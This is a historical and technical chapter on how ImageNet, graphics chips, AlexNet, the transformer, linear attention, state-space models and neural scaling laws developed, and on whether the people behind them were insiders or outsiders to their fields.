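
### ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li, who led the team that built ImageNet, was giving little thought to neural networks. Her first degree was in physics, and one of her advisers for her doctorate at Caltech was Christof Koch, the neuroscientist whom Hopfield's programme had attracted. By the time she became a professor of computer science at Princeton in 2007, she was an insider in computer vision. As a student she had built a set of 9,000 images in 101 categories and found that programs did better when they trained on more varied images.

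Li's plan for a much larger dataset drew on psychology, according to Understanding AI. The vision scientist Irving Biederman had estimated that an average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of object, which suggested how large the dataset should be. The categories came from WordNet, a database of English words that the psychologist George Miller had started at Princeton in the 1980s to study how people organise words in memory. WordNet groups synonyms together and links each group to a broader one, so that "husky" leads to "working dog", then "dog", and eventually "mammal". Li removed verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns such as "truth", leaving about 22,000 categories.

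Li's team collected candidate pictures from the web and needed people to check them. She had planned to hire Princeton undergraduates, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. They used Amazon Mechanical Turk instead, a website where people around the world do small tasks for pay, and finished in about two years. Three people checked each of the 14 million images in the final set, for a total of at least 42 million judgements.

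A mentor told Li, "I think you've taken this idea way too far." Most of her colleagues doubted that the programs of the time could use so many images. In 2009 the computer vision conference accepted her paper, but only as a poster.

Li started an annual contest in 2010 to attract interest, using 1,000 of the categories and about 1.4 million images. Eleven teams entered the first year, and support vector machines won that year and the next, with only slight improvements. Li later wrote that she began to wonder whether the critics had been right.

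### Graphics chips

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication. A layer with 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs has a million weights, and the network multiplies each weight by an input. None of these multiplications depends on the result of another, so a chip with enough arithmetic units could do them all at once. The backward pass is mostly the same kind of work.

An ordinary processor (CPU) is built to run varied instructions in order. Hooker (2020) explains in *The Hardware Lottery* that it must also fetch data from memory through a narrow channel, which makes large matrix multiplications slow. A graphics chip (GPU) instead has hundreds of simple arithmetic units. Video games need these units because a program must recalculate thousands of points and pixels for every frame, usually with the same formula for each.

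Early users of graphics chips for other kinds of calculation had to disguise their calculations as drawing operations. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, a system for programming its chips directly. A programmer writes a short program, and many units on the chip run it at the same time on different data. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had in mind tasks such as weather simulation and the search for oil. Investors disliked the expense. By the end of 2008 the share price had fallen by 70 per cent, though shares in general did badly that year. Downloads of CUDA declined for three years after 2009.

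Several groups used graphics chips for neural networks before AlexNet. Kumar Chellapilla and two colleagues at Microsoft did so in 2006, before CUDA was available, and Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng of Stanford University did so in 2009. From 2010, Dan Cireşan's group, in Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, used them to train deep networks with plain backpropagation.

| Group | Year | What they trained | Reported speed-up over a CPU |
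|---|---|---|---|
| Chellapilla and colleagues | 2006 | Convolutional networks | 3 to 4 times |
| Raina, Madhavan and Ng | 2009 | Layer-by-layer pretraining | Up to 70 times |
| Cireşan's group | 2010 | Ordinary deep networks | About 40 times |
| Cireşan's group | 2011 | Convolutional networks | 10 to 60 times |

Using graphics chips, Raina and his colleagues cut the time to train a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. Such speedups depend heavily on how well the CPU version is written. In 2010 engineers at Intel, which sold CPUs, tuned both versions of 14 common calculations and found that the graphics chip was only about 2.5 times as fast on average. Intel had an interest in that result, but it is still a reason to treat the higher figures as upper limits.

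Cireşan's 2010 network misread only 0.35 per cent of the MNIST digits, without any pretraining. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a history from the Computer History Museum, reports that the group's convolutional network won four image recognition contests in 2011. In one, on traffic signs, it made half as many errors as people did and a third as many as the next best program, which LeCun had helped to write. Schmidhuber cites this result in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* to dispute a claim by Hinton, LeCun and Bengio that most researchers had abandoned convolutional networks until 2012. He is defending his own laboratory's claim to have been first, but the contests did take place.

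Hinton's group also began using CUDA for speech recognition in 2009. Hinton recommended Nvidia's cards to a thousand researchers at a conference, then asked the company for a free one, but it refused.

### AlexNet

Sutskever believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, and ImageNet gave him a way to test this. He persuaded Alex Krizhevsky, another of Hinton's students and unusually good at programming graphics chips, to train a convolutional network on the dataset. Krizhevsky did this on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. According to Hsu, Hinton said that Sutskever thought they should do it, Krizhevsky "made it work" and Hinton got the Nobel Prize.

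The design was close to that of LeCun's networks. The figures below for LeCun's network describe the 1998 version that read digits.

| | LeCun's network, 1998 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 7 | 8 |
| Weights | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Training images | 60,000 | 1.2 million |
| Image size | 32 by 32 pixels, grey | 224 by 224 pixels, colour |
| Hidden units | S-shaped | Rectified |

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before. The convolutional layers need far fewer weights because the units in each feature map share the same ones. The first convolutional layer has 96 feature maps, each with 363 weights for a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, or about 35,000 weights in all. The first fully connected layer connects 9,216 units to 4,096 others and needs about 38 million weights,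 more than half the network's total.

With so many weights, the network could easily have memorised its training images. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's 2012 paper on the network, gives two main remedies. The program trained on random 224 by 224 patches of slightly larger images and on their mirror images, which gave 2,048 versions of each picture. It also used dropout, which switches off each unit in two of the fully connected layers with probability one half at every training step, so that no unit can rely on particular others. Rectified units made training faster. In one test, a smaller network with rectified units reached the same training error six times as fast as one with S-shaped units.

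Krizhevsky trained the network on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards because it was too big for one card's memory. Training took five or six days. He and his colleagues left out layer-by-layer pretraining to keep things simple, although they expected it to help.

The contest counted an answer as wrong if a program's top five guesses did not include the correct label. The test images changed from year to year, but the results are roughly comparable.

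| Contest entry | Error (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Winner, 2010 | 28.2 |
| Winner, 2011 | 25.8 |
| Runner-up, 2012 | 26.2 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 15.3 |

The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on ImageNet's full collection. A single network, with an error rate of about 18 per cent on a separate set of images, would still have won easily. The runner-up combined several classifiers that used hand-designed features.

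Krizhevsky presented the results at a computer vision conference in Florence. A researcher Cardon and colleagues interviewed recalled that the audience was stunned, because the network had outperformed systems that reflected ten years of careful design. When someone asked whether the network would still work if the image moved, Krizhevsky did not understand the question, and LeCun answered it for him. Li asked LeCun whether these networks were fundamentally different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun said they were exactly the same.

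The interviewee also said that Krizhevsky seemed to be 17 and that Hinton knew nothing about computer vision. Neither is true, since Krizhevsky was a graduate student and Hinton's CIFAR programme was largely about vision. Still, judged by where they usually published, the team's members were insiders to ML and outsiders to computer vision, the field whose contest they won. Many experienced vision researchers in Florence were unconvinced, but they soon adopted the method. According to Hsu, almost none of the leading papers in computer vision used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards. Google paid $44 million for the small company that Hinton and his two students had formed.

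### Which ingredient was decisive

Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argues that hardware and software often decide which ideas succeed. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available machines, not because it is better than its competitors. Her main example of the resulting harm is the delay in adopting neural networks. Backpropagation and convolutional networks were in place by 1989, but most researchers accepted deep networks only about two decades later. She attributes most of the delay to CPUs, and its end to a "hardware fluke", the reuse of chips made for games.

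The years before AlexNet allow a rough check, because different groups tried combinations that lacked one of the three ingredients.

| What was missing | Nearest attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A very large labelled dataset | Cireşan's networks, 2011 | Won four contests, but most vision researchers did not switch |
| Neural networks | Support vector machines on ImageNet, 2010 and 2011 | Slight improvements |
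| Graphics chips | A Google network on 16,000 CPU cores, 2012 | Learned to detect cats from unlabelled video, using 1,000 machines |

Graphics chips were not strictly necessary, since Google trained its network without them. But it used 1,000 machines, and few laboratories had that many. Hooker writes that another group matched the result a year later with four graphics chips, though the group itself reported using three machines fitted with them.

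AlexNet took five or six days to train on two graphics cards. If each card was 10 to 60 times as fast as a CPU, one CPU would have taken between about three months and two years. Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting the network and retraining it, which would have been impractical at that speed. LeCun could not have trained AlexNet in the 1990s, so Hooker is probably right that chips explain much of the timing.

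The chips would not have been enough without the data. Even with 1.2 million images, AlexNet overfitted badly without dropout, and with only LeCun's 60,000 digits there would have been little reason to build so large a network. ImageNet also came with a contest that vision researchers took seriously, which Cireşan's smaller datasets did not. A larger dataset would probably have appeared soon anyway, since the web was full of pictures and Mechanical Turk made labelling cheap. The neural network researchers had the least control over the timing, although someone had to keep working on the method until the chips and data were available.

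AlexNet also fits only half of Hooker's definition. Neural networks lost for years partly because of the hardware, but they won in 2012 because they made fewer mistakes. The chips let them show an advantage they already had in principle. *First Tragedy, then Parse*, a 2023 paper on the history of language research, accepts that hardware influences research but points out that researchers also influence hardware, so on this view only the first win was luck. The paper adds that Kuhn had already described new tools as products of the dominant paradigm.

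### Chips and software since 2012

Chip makers have since designed their products around neural networks. A GTX 580 could do about 1.6 trillion calculations a second. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can do nearly 1,000 trillion, partly because it works with less precise numbers, which neural networks tolerate well. Google has used its own matrix multiplication chips, called TPUs, since 2015. Companies now link tens of thousands of such chips to train one model.

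Better software removed a second obstacle. In the 1980s most AI researchers used LISP or Prolog, which suited symbolic AI but made neural networks awkward to program. Hooker calls this a software lottery. Krizhevsky still had to write his own code for convolutions in CUDA. With current frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX, a researcher describes only the forward pass, and the software computes the backward pass using the kind of sweep that Linnainmaa described in 1970. A student can now build a network like AlexNet in a few dozen lines of code.

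This convenience favours ideas that resemble existing ones. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so manufacturers design for models that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) likewise warns that chips optimised for transformers, the design behind most language models, could hold back alternatives such as diffusion models that write text, even if these would be better in the long run.

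Hinton himself may have run into this obstacle. In 2017 he and two colleagues proposed capsule networks, which they hoped would recognise objects from new angles better than convolutional networks do. Hooker reports that capsule networks' unusual operations run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. She does not claim that capsule networks would otherwise have beaten convolutional networks, and she admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on different hardware.

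## The transformer

The AlexNet team changed computer vision as outsiders. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, is a clearer case of insiders changing their own field. Eight people worked on it at Google and published it in 2017, building it mostly from parts that other ML researchers had developed for translating text.

### Translation with recurrent networks

Sentences vary in length, which is awkward for a network with a fixed number of inputs. A recurrent network gets round this by reading one word at a time and keeping a list of numbers, the hidden state, which it updates after each word:

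h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1})

Here x_t is the current word and h_{t−1} is the state after the previous word. The error signal travels back through every step, so it fades over a long text much as it does in a deep network. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reduced this problem with long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network that learns which parts of its state to keep.

In 2014 two groups, one of which included Sutskever of the AlexNet team, used recurrent networks to translate. One network, the encoder, read the sentence and compressed it into a fixed-length list of numbers. Another, the decoder, wrote the translation from that list. These sequence-to-sequence models had to fit a fifty-word sentence into the same space as a five-word one, and they did badly on long sentences.

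Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio removed this bottleneck in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). Their encoder keeps a separate list of numbers for each source word. Before the decoder writes each new word, it scores all the source words for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weighted average of the lists. To translate "the man" as "l'homme", for example, the decoder needs to put weight on both English words, because the form of the French article depends on the noun.

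Their method raised the score on English-to-French translation from 17.8 to 26.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100. An older statistical system scored higher, at 33.3, but after longer training the new network slightly beat it on sentences without rare words, by 36.2 to 35.6.

Bengio, one of the leaders of the deep learning revival, and Kyunghyun Cho worked at the University of Montreal. Insiders came up with this weighting, which researchers came to call attention, before Google's team took it up.

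### Queries, keys and values

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, define attention by the formula

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

In self-attention, the network multiplies each word's list of numbers by three grids of learned weights to produce three new lists, called the word's query, key and value. The query represents what information would help interpret the word, the key represents what kind of information the word can supply, and the value is that information. Q, K and V hold these lists for all the words, and d is the length of a key. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

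*Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), Google's announcement of the design, uses the example of "bank", whose meaning depends on whether "road" or "river" appears nearby. Suppose the text is "the river bank" and the query for "bank" is (2, 0, 1, 1). To score each word, the model multiplies each number in the query by the number in the same position in that word's key, then adds the products. It divides each score by √4 = 2 because the keys here have four numbers.

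| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| river | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| bank | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0.5, 0.5) |

If the first number in a value stands for water and the second for money, "bank" starts out evenly split between them. The weighted average of the three values is (0.79, 0.12), so the new description of "bank" is mostly about water. The numbers in a real network rarely have such clear meanings.

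Dividing by √d matters more for longer keys. Scores tend to grow with key length, and very large scores make the softmax put nearly all the weight on one word. The slope of the softmax is then close to zero, so gradient descent hardly works.

The 2017 network runs eight such calculations side by side, each with its own learned weights, so that one can link a pronoun to its noun while another links a verb to its object. A version with only one scored 0.9 BLEU points lower on a development test. A small ordinary network then processes each word separately, and these steps repeat six times. A weighted average ignores order, so the network also adds a pattern of numbers that marks each word's position. Without it, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would look the same.

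### Removing recurrence

Before 2017, researchers nearly always used attention as an addition to a recurrent network. Google's team kept the attention and removed the recurrence.

A recurrent network cannot process the fiftieth word until it has finished the forty-ninth, so much of a graphics chip's capacity for parallel work goes unused. Self-attention scores each pair of words independently, so the chip can calculate all the scores at once with a few large matrix multiplications. Information also passes between the first and fiftieth words in one step instead of 49. The transformer still writes its translation one word at a time, so the gain in speed comes mainly in training, when the correct translation is already known.

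How much arithmetic self-attention saves depends on the length of the text. For n words, each described by d numbers, the work in a self-attention layer grows with n² × d and in a recurrent layer with n × d². With 50 words and 512 numbers, n² × d is about 1.3 million and n × d² is about 13 million. When n is larger than d, here above 512 words, self-attention needs more arithmetic than recurrence.

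Vaswani and colleagues compared their network with earlier systems on standard translation tests. They estimated the computation from the training time, the number of chips and the speed of each chip.

| System | English to German (BLEU) | English to French (BLEU) | Computation for German (10¹⁸ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent translator | 24.6 | 39.9 | 23 |
| Convolutional network | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 |
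| Several convolutional networks combined | 26.4 | 41.3 | 77 |
| Small transformer | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Large transformer | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 |

The small transformer trained in 12 hours on eight Nvidia chips, and the large one took three and a half days. For French, the large transformer needed about a sixth of the computation of Google's recurrent translator. It clearly beat earlier systems on German, but the French result is a little uncertain because Vaswani and colleagues report a score of 41.0 in one passage and 41.8 elsewhere. The lower score would fall just short of the combined convolutional networks.

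With little adjustment, the same design also identified the grammatical structure of English sentences better than almost all earlier systems. Researchers had been building specialised programs for this task for decades.

### The eight authors

The authors listed their names in random order and described their contributions in a footnote. The table combines that footnote with biographical accounts.

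| Author | Training | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Jakob Uszkoreit | University in Germany; gave up plans for a doctorate | Proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention |
| Illia Polosukhin | Applied mathematics and computer science in Ukraine | Built the first models with Vaswani |
| Ashish Vaswani | Doctorate in statistical machine translation | Built the first models with Polosukhin |
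| Noam Shazeer | Mathematics and computer science; left graduate school | Scaled attention, parallel attention heads, position patterns |
| Niki Parmar | Master's degree | Built and tested many variants |
| Llion Jones | Master's degree | Early code and variants |
| Łukasz Kaiser | Doctorate in logic | The software library, with Gomez |
| Aidan Gomez | Undergraduate in Toronto's ML group | The software library, with Kaiser |

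Uszkoreit grew up around computational linguistics, as his father, Hans, is well known in the field. He began working on self-attention at Google in about 2014. In 2016 he and three colleagues published a small network that used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another. His colleagues then turned to using the idea in Google's products, while he wanted to try it on larger tasks. Over lunch he suggested it to Polosukhin, who needed a fast way to answer questions typed into Google's search page. Vaswani, who worked in the next building, heard about it and joined them.

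The early models only matched LSTM networks. They improved on them after Shazeer, who had been at Google since 2000, overheard a conversation about the project and joined the team. According to a Financial Times account, *Transformers the Google scientists who pioneered an AI revolution*, he overheard Uszkoreit and Vaswani in a hallway. Shazeer has recalled hearing Vaswani and Parmar near Kaiser's desk. In both accounts he joined by chance, and his colleagues credit his rewritten code with much of the improvement. In the last weeks the team removed one component after another to see which ones the network needed.

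Some insiders doubted the idea. Uszkoreit says it raised eyebrows because it threw out the existing designs, and his father was sceptical too. But the team had a benchmark that others already trusted, and the resistance did not last. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2017, Hochreiter, the co-inventor of LSTM, came to the poster to praise the work. Google's executives were slower to see its importance than OpenAI, where Sutskever, who by then led research, suggested that Alec Radford work on it. That led to the first GPT models.

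### How far they were insiders

All eight authors were insiders by employment, and several had already published on neural networks, but their training was more mixed. Kaiser was a tenured researcher in Paris working on logic and automata theory before he turned to ML, according to Ingeniøren's speaker biography, *Lukasz Kaiser*. His doctoral thesis, *Logic and Games on Automatic Structures*, jointly won a 2009 prize for dissertations in logic, language and information. Shazeer won a gold medal with a perfect score at the 1994 International Mathematical Olympiad.

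Neither Kaiser nor Shazeer brought in an idea from his first subject. By 2016 Kaiser had published on neural networks with Sutskever, and he worked mainly on the transformer's software. Shazeer had spent about five years on deep learning, and his contributions were improvements to attention, which ML researchers were already using. Mathematical ability surely helped him, but attention needs little mathematics beyond multiplying matrices.

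The authors look more like outsiders if outsiders are people without academic standing. Only Vaswani and Kaiser had doctorates, and Gomez had an internship that Google meant for doctoral students. This supports Kuhn's remark about the young better than his remark about newcomers, since Gomez came from Hinton's department and had already been reading Google researchers' work and writing to them about it.

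Schmidhuber raises a different objection, that the main idea was already decades old. In 1991, in Munich, he described a network that learns to change the weights of another network while reading its input. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) shows how this relates to attention.

If the softmax is left out of the example above, the scores 4 and 2 act directly as weights, and the result for "bank" is 4 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.5, 0.5) = (5, 1). The network can get the same result without keeping the keys and values. It multiplies every number in a word's value by every number in its key and adds the products to a grid:

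| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Money | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Multiplying this grid by the query (2, 0, 1, 1) gives (5, 1) again. The grid is the "fast weights" that Schmidhuber's 1991 network learned to write. It stays the same size however long the text is, whereas an ordinary transformer has to store the key and value of every word.

The equivalence is exact only for linear attention, which replaces the softmax with a simpler function, and only without the step that makes the weights add up to 1. The 2017 transformer used the softmax. Vaswani and colleagues cite Schmidhuber's work on recurrent networks but not his 1991 work, so there is no sign that they drew on it. The computer scientist Andreas Maier, in his 2026 essay *Five Months in Munich*, credits Schmidhuber with the early work but argues that the 2017 team found the combination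 of attention, position information, training methods and suitability for hardware that made the method work on real text.

That is a fair division of credit, similar to the one between Linnainmaa and Rumelhart's group for backpropagation. It does not weaken the case for insiders, because Schmidhuber was a computer scientist working on neural networks. Physicists have a smaller claim. In 2021 researchers showed that attention is closely related to the high-capacity networks that Krotov and Hopfield had described in 2016, but by then the transformer was already in wide use.

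### What the strongest models use in 2026

Companies publish little about how their best models work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* identifies the Gemini 2.5 models of 2025 as transformers with a "mixture of experts", in which each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only some of the network's weights. Shazeer also helped develop this method. OpenAI's name for its models, GPT, stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", but the company has not published the full design of its recent ones.

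More is known about open-weight models, which anyone can download. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is among the strongest in late 2026. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* lists 93 layers in the model's main network, 69 of which use a form of linear attention called Kimi Delta Attention. These layers keep a fixed-size memory, like the grid above, and update it as they process the text. This is a kind of recurrence, so about three-quarters of the layers partly restore what the 2017 team removed. The other 24 layers still compare words directly, but each query uses at most 2,048 earlier positions.

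The word "delta" in the name traces back to work in Schmidhuber's laboratory. If new entries are only ever added to the grid, it eventually fills up and the entries interfere with one another, as patterns do in a Hopfield network. Schlag and colleagues therefore had the network look up what the grid already holds for a key and store only a correction. If the grid returns 0.8 where the new value is 1, plain addition would make it return 1.8. The corrected rule, with a rate of 0.5, makes it return 0.9. This is Widrow and Hoff's learning rule from 1960. A follow-up paper, *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), calls the design the Delta Net. Other ML researchers later made it efficient on parallel chips. *Kimi Linear*, Moonshot's technical report on an earlier model, presents its own layer as an extension of that work. The report describes a mixture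 of these layers and ordinary attention as the first such design to beat full attention in fair comparisons.

### Proposed successors

At an Nvidia event in 2024, Gomez said, "I think the world needs something better than the transformer," as Nvidia reports. One candidate is the state-space model, which takes its mathematics from control theory. Like the equations for planning a flight, it uses a state that sums up everything in the past that matters for the future:

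x_t = A x_{t−1} + B u_t,  y_t = C x_t

Here u is the input, x the state and y the output. In the simplest case each is a single number. If A is 0.9, an input keeps 35 per cent of its effect after ten steps and about 0.5 per cent after fifty. In 2021 Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré of Stanford University chose the matrices A, B and C so that a network could remember much longer sequences. In 2023 Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba, a network that adjusts these quantities for each word, so it can retain a name and quickly discard a filler word.

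The models use equations from control theory, but control engineers did not build them. Gu and Dao both took doctorates in computer science at Stanford, worked in university computer science departments and published at ML conferences. Dao had also written widely used software that makes ordinary attention faster. Like Quinlan, they were insiders who used an idea from another subject.

So far, developers have mostly added state-space models to the transformer instead of replacing it. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, for example, mix Mamba layers with attention. Text diffusion, the other main candidate to replace the transformer, also keeps attention. Nvidia's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* describes a model that Google DeepMind adapted from Gemma 4, one of its own transformers. The model writes 256 tokens in parallel and can produce more than 1,100 tokens a second.

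## Scaling laws and the physicists who measured them

Transformers ran well on many chips at once, so companies willing to pay could train much larger models. In January 2020 a team at OpenAI published formulas, now known as scaling laws, that predicted how much the extra computation would improve a model's performance. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the work, were theoretical physicists who had taken up machine learning about two years earlier. Most of their colleagues on the project were experienced ML researchers.

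### Loss and power laws

The loss of a language model measures how badly it predicts the next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If "chocolate" gets 0.2, the loss for that token is −ln(0.2), or about 1.61. If it gets 1, the loss is 0. The model's loss is the average over a long text it has not seen. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A loss of 1.61 means a perplexity of 5, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

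A power law has the form y = c × x^(−α). Multiplying x by ten multiplies y by the same factor, 10^(−α), whatever the value of x. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line with slope −α. A laboratory can therefore measure small, cheap models, fit a line to the results, and extend it to predict the result for an expensive model before training it.

### What the OpenAI team found

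Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated, and ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The team fitted one power law for each of three quantities, and each law holds when the other two are plentiful. For model size, with N as the number of parameters, the law is

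L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The exponent of 0.076 means that ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076) = 0.84, a cut of about 16 per cent.

| Quantity | Exponent | Cut in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16 per cent | 9,100 times |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 20 per cent | 1,500 times |
| Computation | 0.050 | 11 per cent | 1 million times |

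The formula for model size shows why a company might pay for returns that look this poor. The last two rows below go beyond the model sizes the team trained.

| Parameters | Predicted loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.83 | 17 |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 11 |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 7.3 |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 5.3 |

The design of the network mattered much less than its size. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a model with 48 narrower layers and about as many parameters. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the lines bending, though they noted that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero.

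Later in 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest model in the study. Its loss was close to the study's trend line, extended to that size. Kaplan and McCandlish co-wrote the GPT-3 paper.

### What Hoffmann and colleagues corrected

Developers could also use the laws to decide how to divide computation between model size and training text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so more computation allows a larger model, more text, or some of each. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as the computation to the power 0.73, and the amount of text only as the power 0.27. By their estimate, a developer with 100 times the computation would do best with a model 29 times as large, trained on 3.5 times as much text.

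Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that this advice was wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. With 100 times the computation, both should be ten times as large. To check this, they trained Chinchilla with the same computation as DeepMind's much larger Gopher. The token counts in the table come from the survey *EfficientLLM* (2025).

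| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | About 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | About 1 | 20 |
| Score on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects | About 60 per cent | 67.5 per cent |

Chinchilla also beat GPT-3, and with a quarter of Gopher's parameters it was cheaper to run.

In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the OpenAI result and traced the disagreement to details of the procedure. One was that Kaplan and colleagues left out the weights that convert between tokens and the network's internal numbers, because the laws came out cleaner without them. In a model with 2 layers and a width of 128, they counted about 390,000 weights and omitted about 6.4 million. In the 48-layer model, the omitted weights add only 5 per cent. Leaving them out made small models seem smaller than they were and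 seem to need less computation than they did, which biased the fit towards larger models.

Hoffmann's group also made a mistake. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate one of the group's three methods, found that the published formula fitted the data badly and that its margins of error were too narrow. Margins that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and the group had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected fit still supported increasing model size and training data together.

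Training on twenty tokens per parameter takes the least compute to reach a given loss, but that ratio doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Developers of small models now often use a much higher ratio. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

### Earlier learning curves

Researchers had been fitting formulas to learning curves for decades. In 1993 Corinna Cortes, Lawrence Jackel, Sara Solla, Vladimir Vapnik and John Denker, at Bell Laboratories, wanted to avoid spending weeks training networks that would perform badly. They assumed that as the number of training examples n grows, test error falls and training error rises towards the same limit, and that both differ from it by b/n^α.

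Suppose a network trained on 1,000 digits misreads 5 per cent of the test digits and 1 per cent of the training digits. Trained on 4,000, it misreads 4 per cent and 2 per cent. The two error rates average 3 per cent in both cases, so that is the limit. The test error's distance from the limit halved when the number of examples quadrupled, so α is 0.5. With 64,000 examples, the distance should be 0.25 percentage points and the test error 3.25 per cent. If a rival network's limit is 2 per cent, there is no need to train this one on the full set.

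All of these researchers except Vapnik had trained as physicists. Other physicists, some of whom had worked on Hopfield networks, were calculating such curves from theory. In 1992 Sebastian Seung, Haim Sompolinsky and Naftali Tishby published a general treatment using statistical mechanics. One surprising result was that a network whose weights can only be +1 or −1 learns some rules suddenly and makes no more errors once it has seen about 1.24 examples per weight.

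Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu compared this kind of theory with practice in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They cite theoretical work from 1992 and 1993, including Shun-ichi Amari's, that predicted exponents of 0.5, 1 or 2 for the effect of more data. Their tests on translation, language modelling, images and speech produced power laws, as expected from the theory, but the exponents for language were below 0.1, far smaller than predicted. With an exponent of 0.5, ten times the data removes 68 per cent of the error, and with 0.095 it removes 20 per cent.

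Hestness had a doctorate in computer science, so measuring these laws did not require a physicist. In September 2019, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* went further and fitted error to model size and data size together, so that small runs could predict the error of a large one. Four months later, the OpenAI team added the law for computation, the rule for dividing a compute budget, and a much wider range of language model sizes.

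### Two newcomers among believers

*这届AI大佬，都是学物理的* (roughly, "Today's AI leaders all studied physics"), by the Chinese journalist 周 (2026), describes how Kaplan and McCandlish came to work on AI. Kaplan, the son of a science fiction writer, took up physics to find out whether faster-than-light spacecraft were possible. He studied at Stanford and Harvard, became a professor at Johns Hopkins, and worked on particle physics, cosmology and string theory. Progress in these fields was slower than he had hoped, and friends told him that AI was becoming important. He began to spend part of his time on it in early 2018. McCandlish wrote his doctorate at Stanford on quantum gravity and joined OpenAI in 2018.

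Kaplan and McCandlish were both outsiders by training. McCandlish worked at OpenAI, but Kaplan was still a physics professor, and the 2020 paper lists Johns Hopkins as his first affiliation. They had already begun publishing in machine learning, having written a 2018 paper with Dario Amodei of OpenAI on how many examples to use in each training step.

Amodei, who guided the scaling project, studied physics, measured nerve cells in the retina for his doctorate, and turned to ML after AlexNet. In 2014 he joined Baidu to work on speech recognition, in the laboratory that later published Hestness's study. The measurements also depended on the rest of the 2020 team. Alec Radford, who had led the first GPT models, worked on both the text data and the transformer code.

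Several people at OpenAI already believed that larger networks would do better. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had held that view since before AlexNet. In 2018 Amodei and Danny Hernandez reported that the computation in the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months. The physicists therefore quantified an effect that OpenAI already expected and had the money to act on, whereas Werbos had tried to persuade a hostile field.

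Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made a similar argument ten months before the OpenAI paper, in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (March 2019). He wrote that 70 years of AI research showed that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers built human knowledge of the subject into their systems. This helped at first, but the systems later lost to simpler methods that used search or learning on faster computers. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers find it more satisfying to build in their own understanding.

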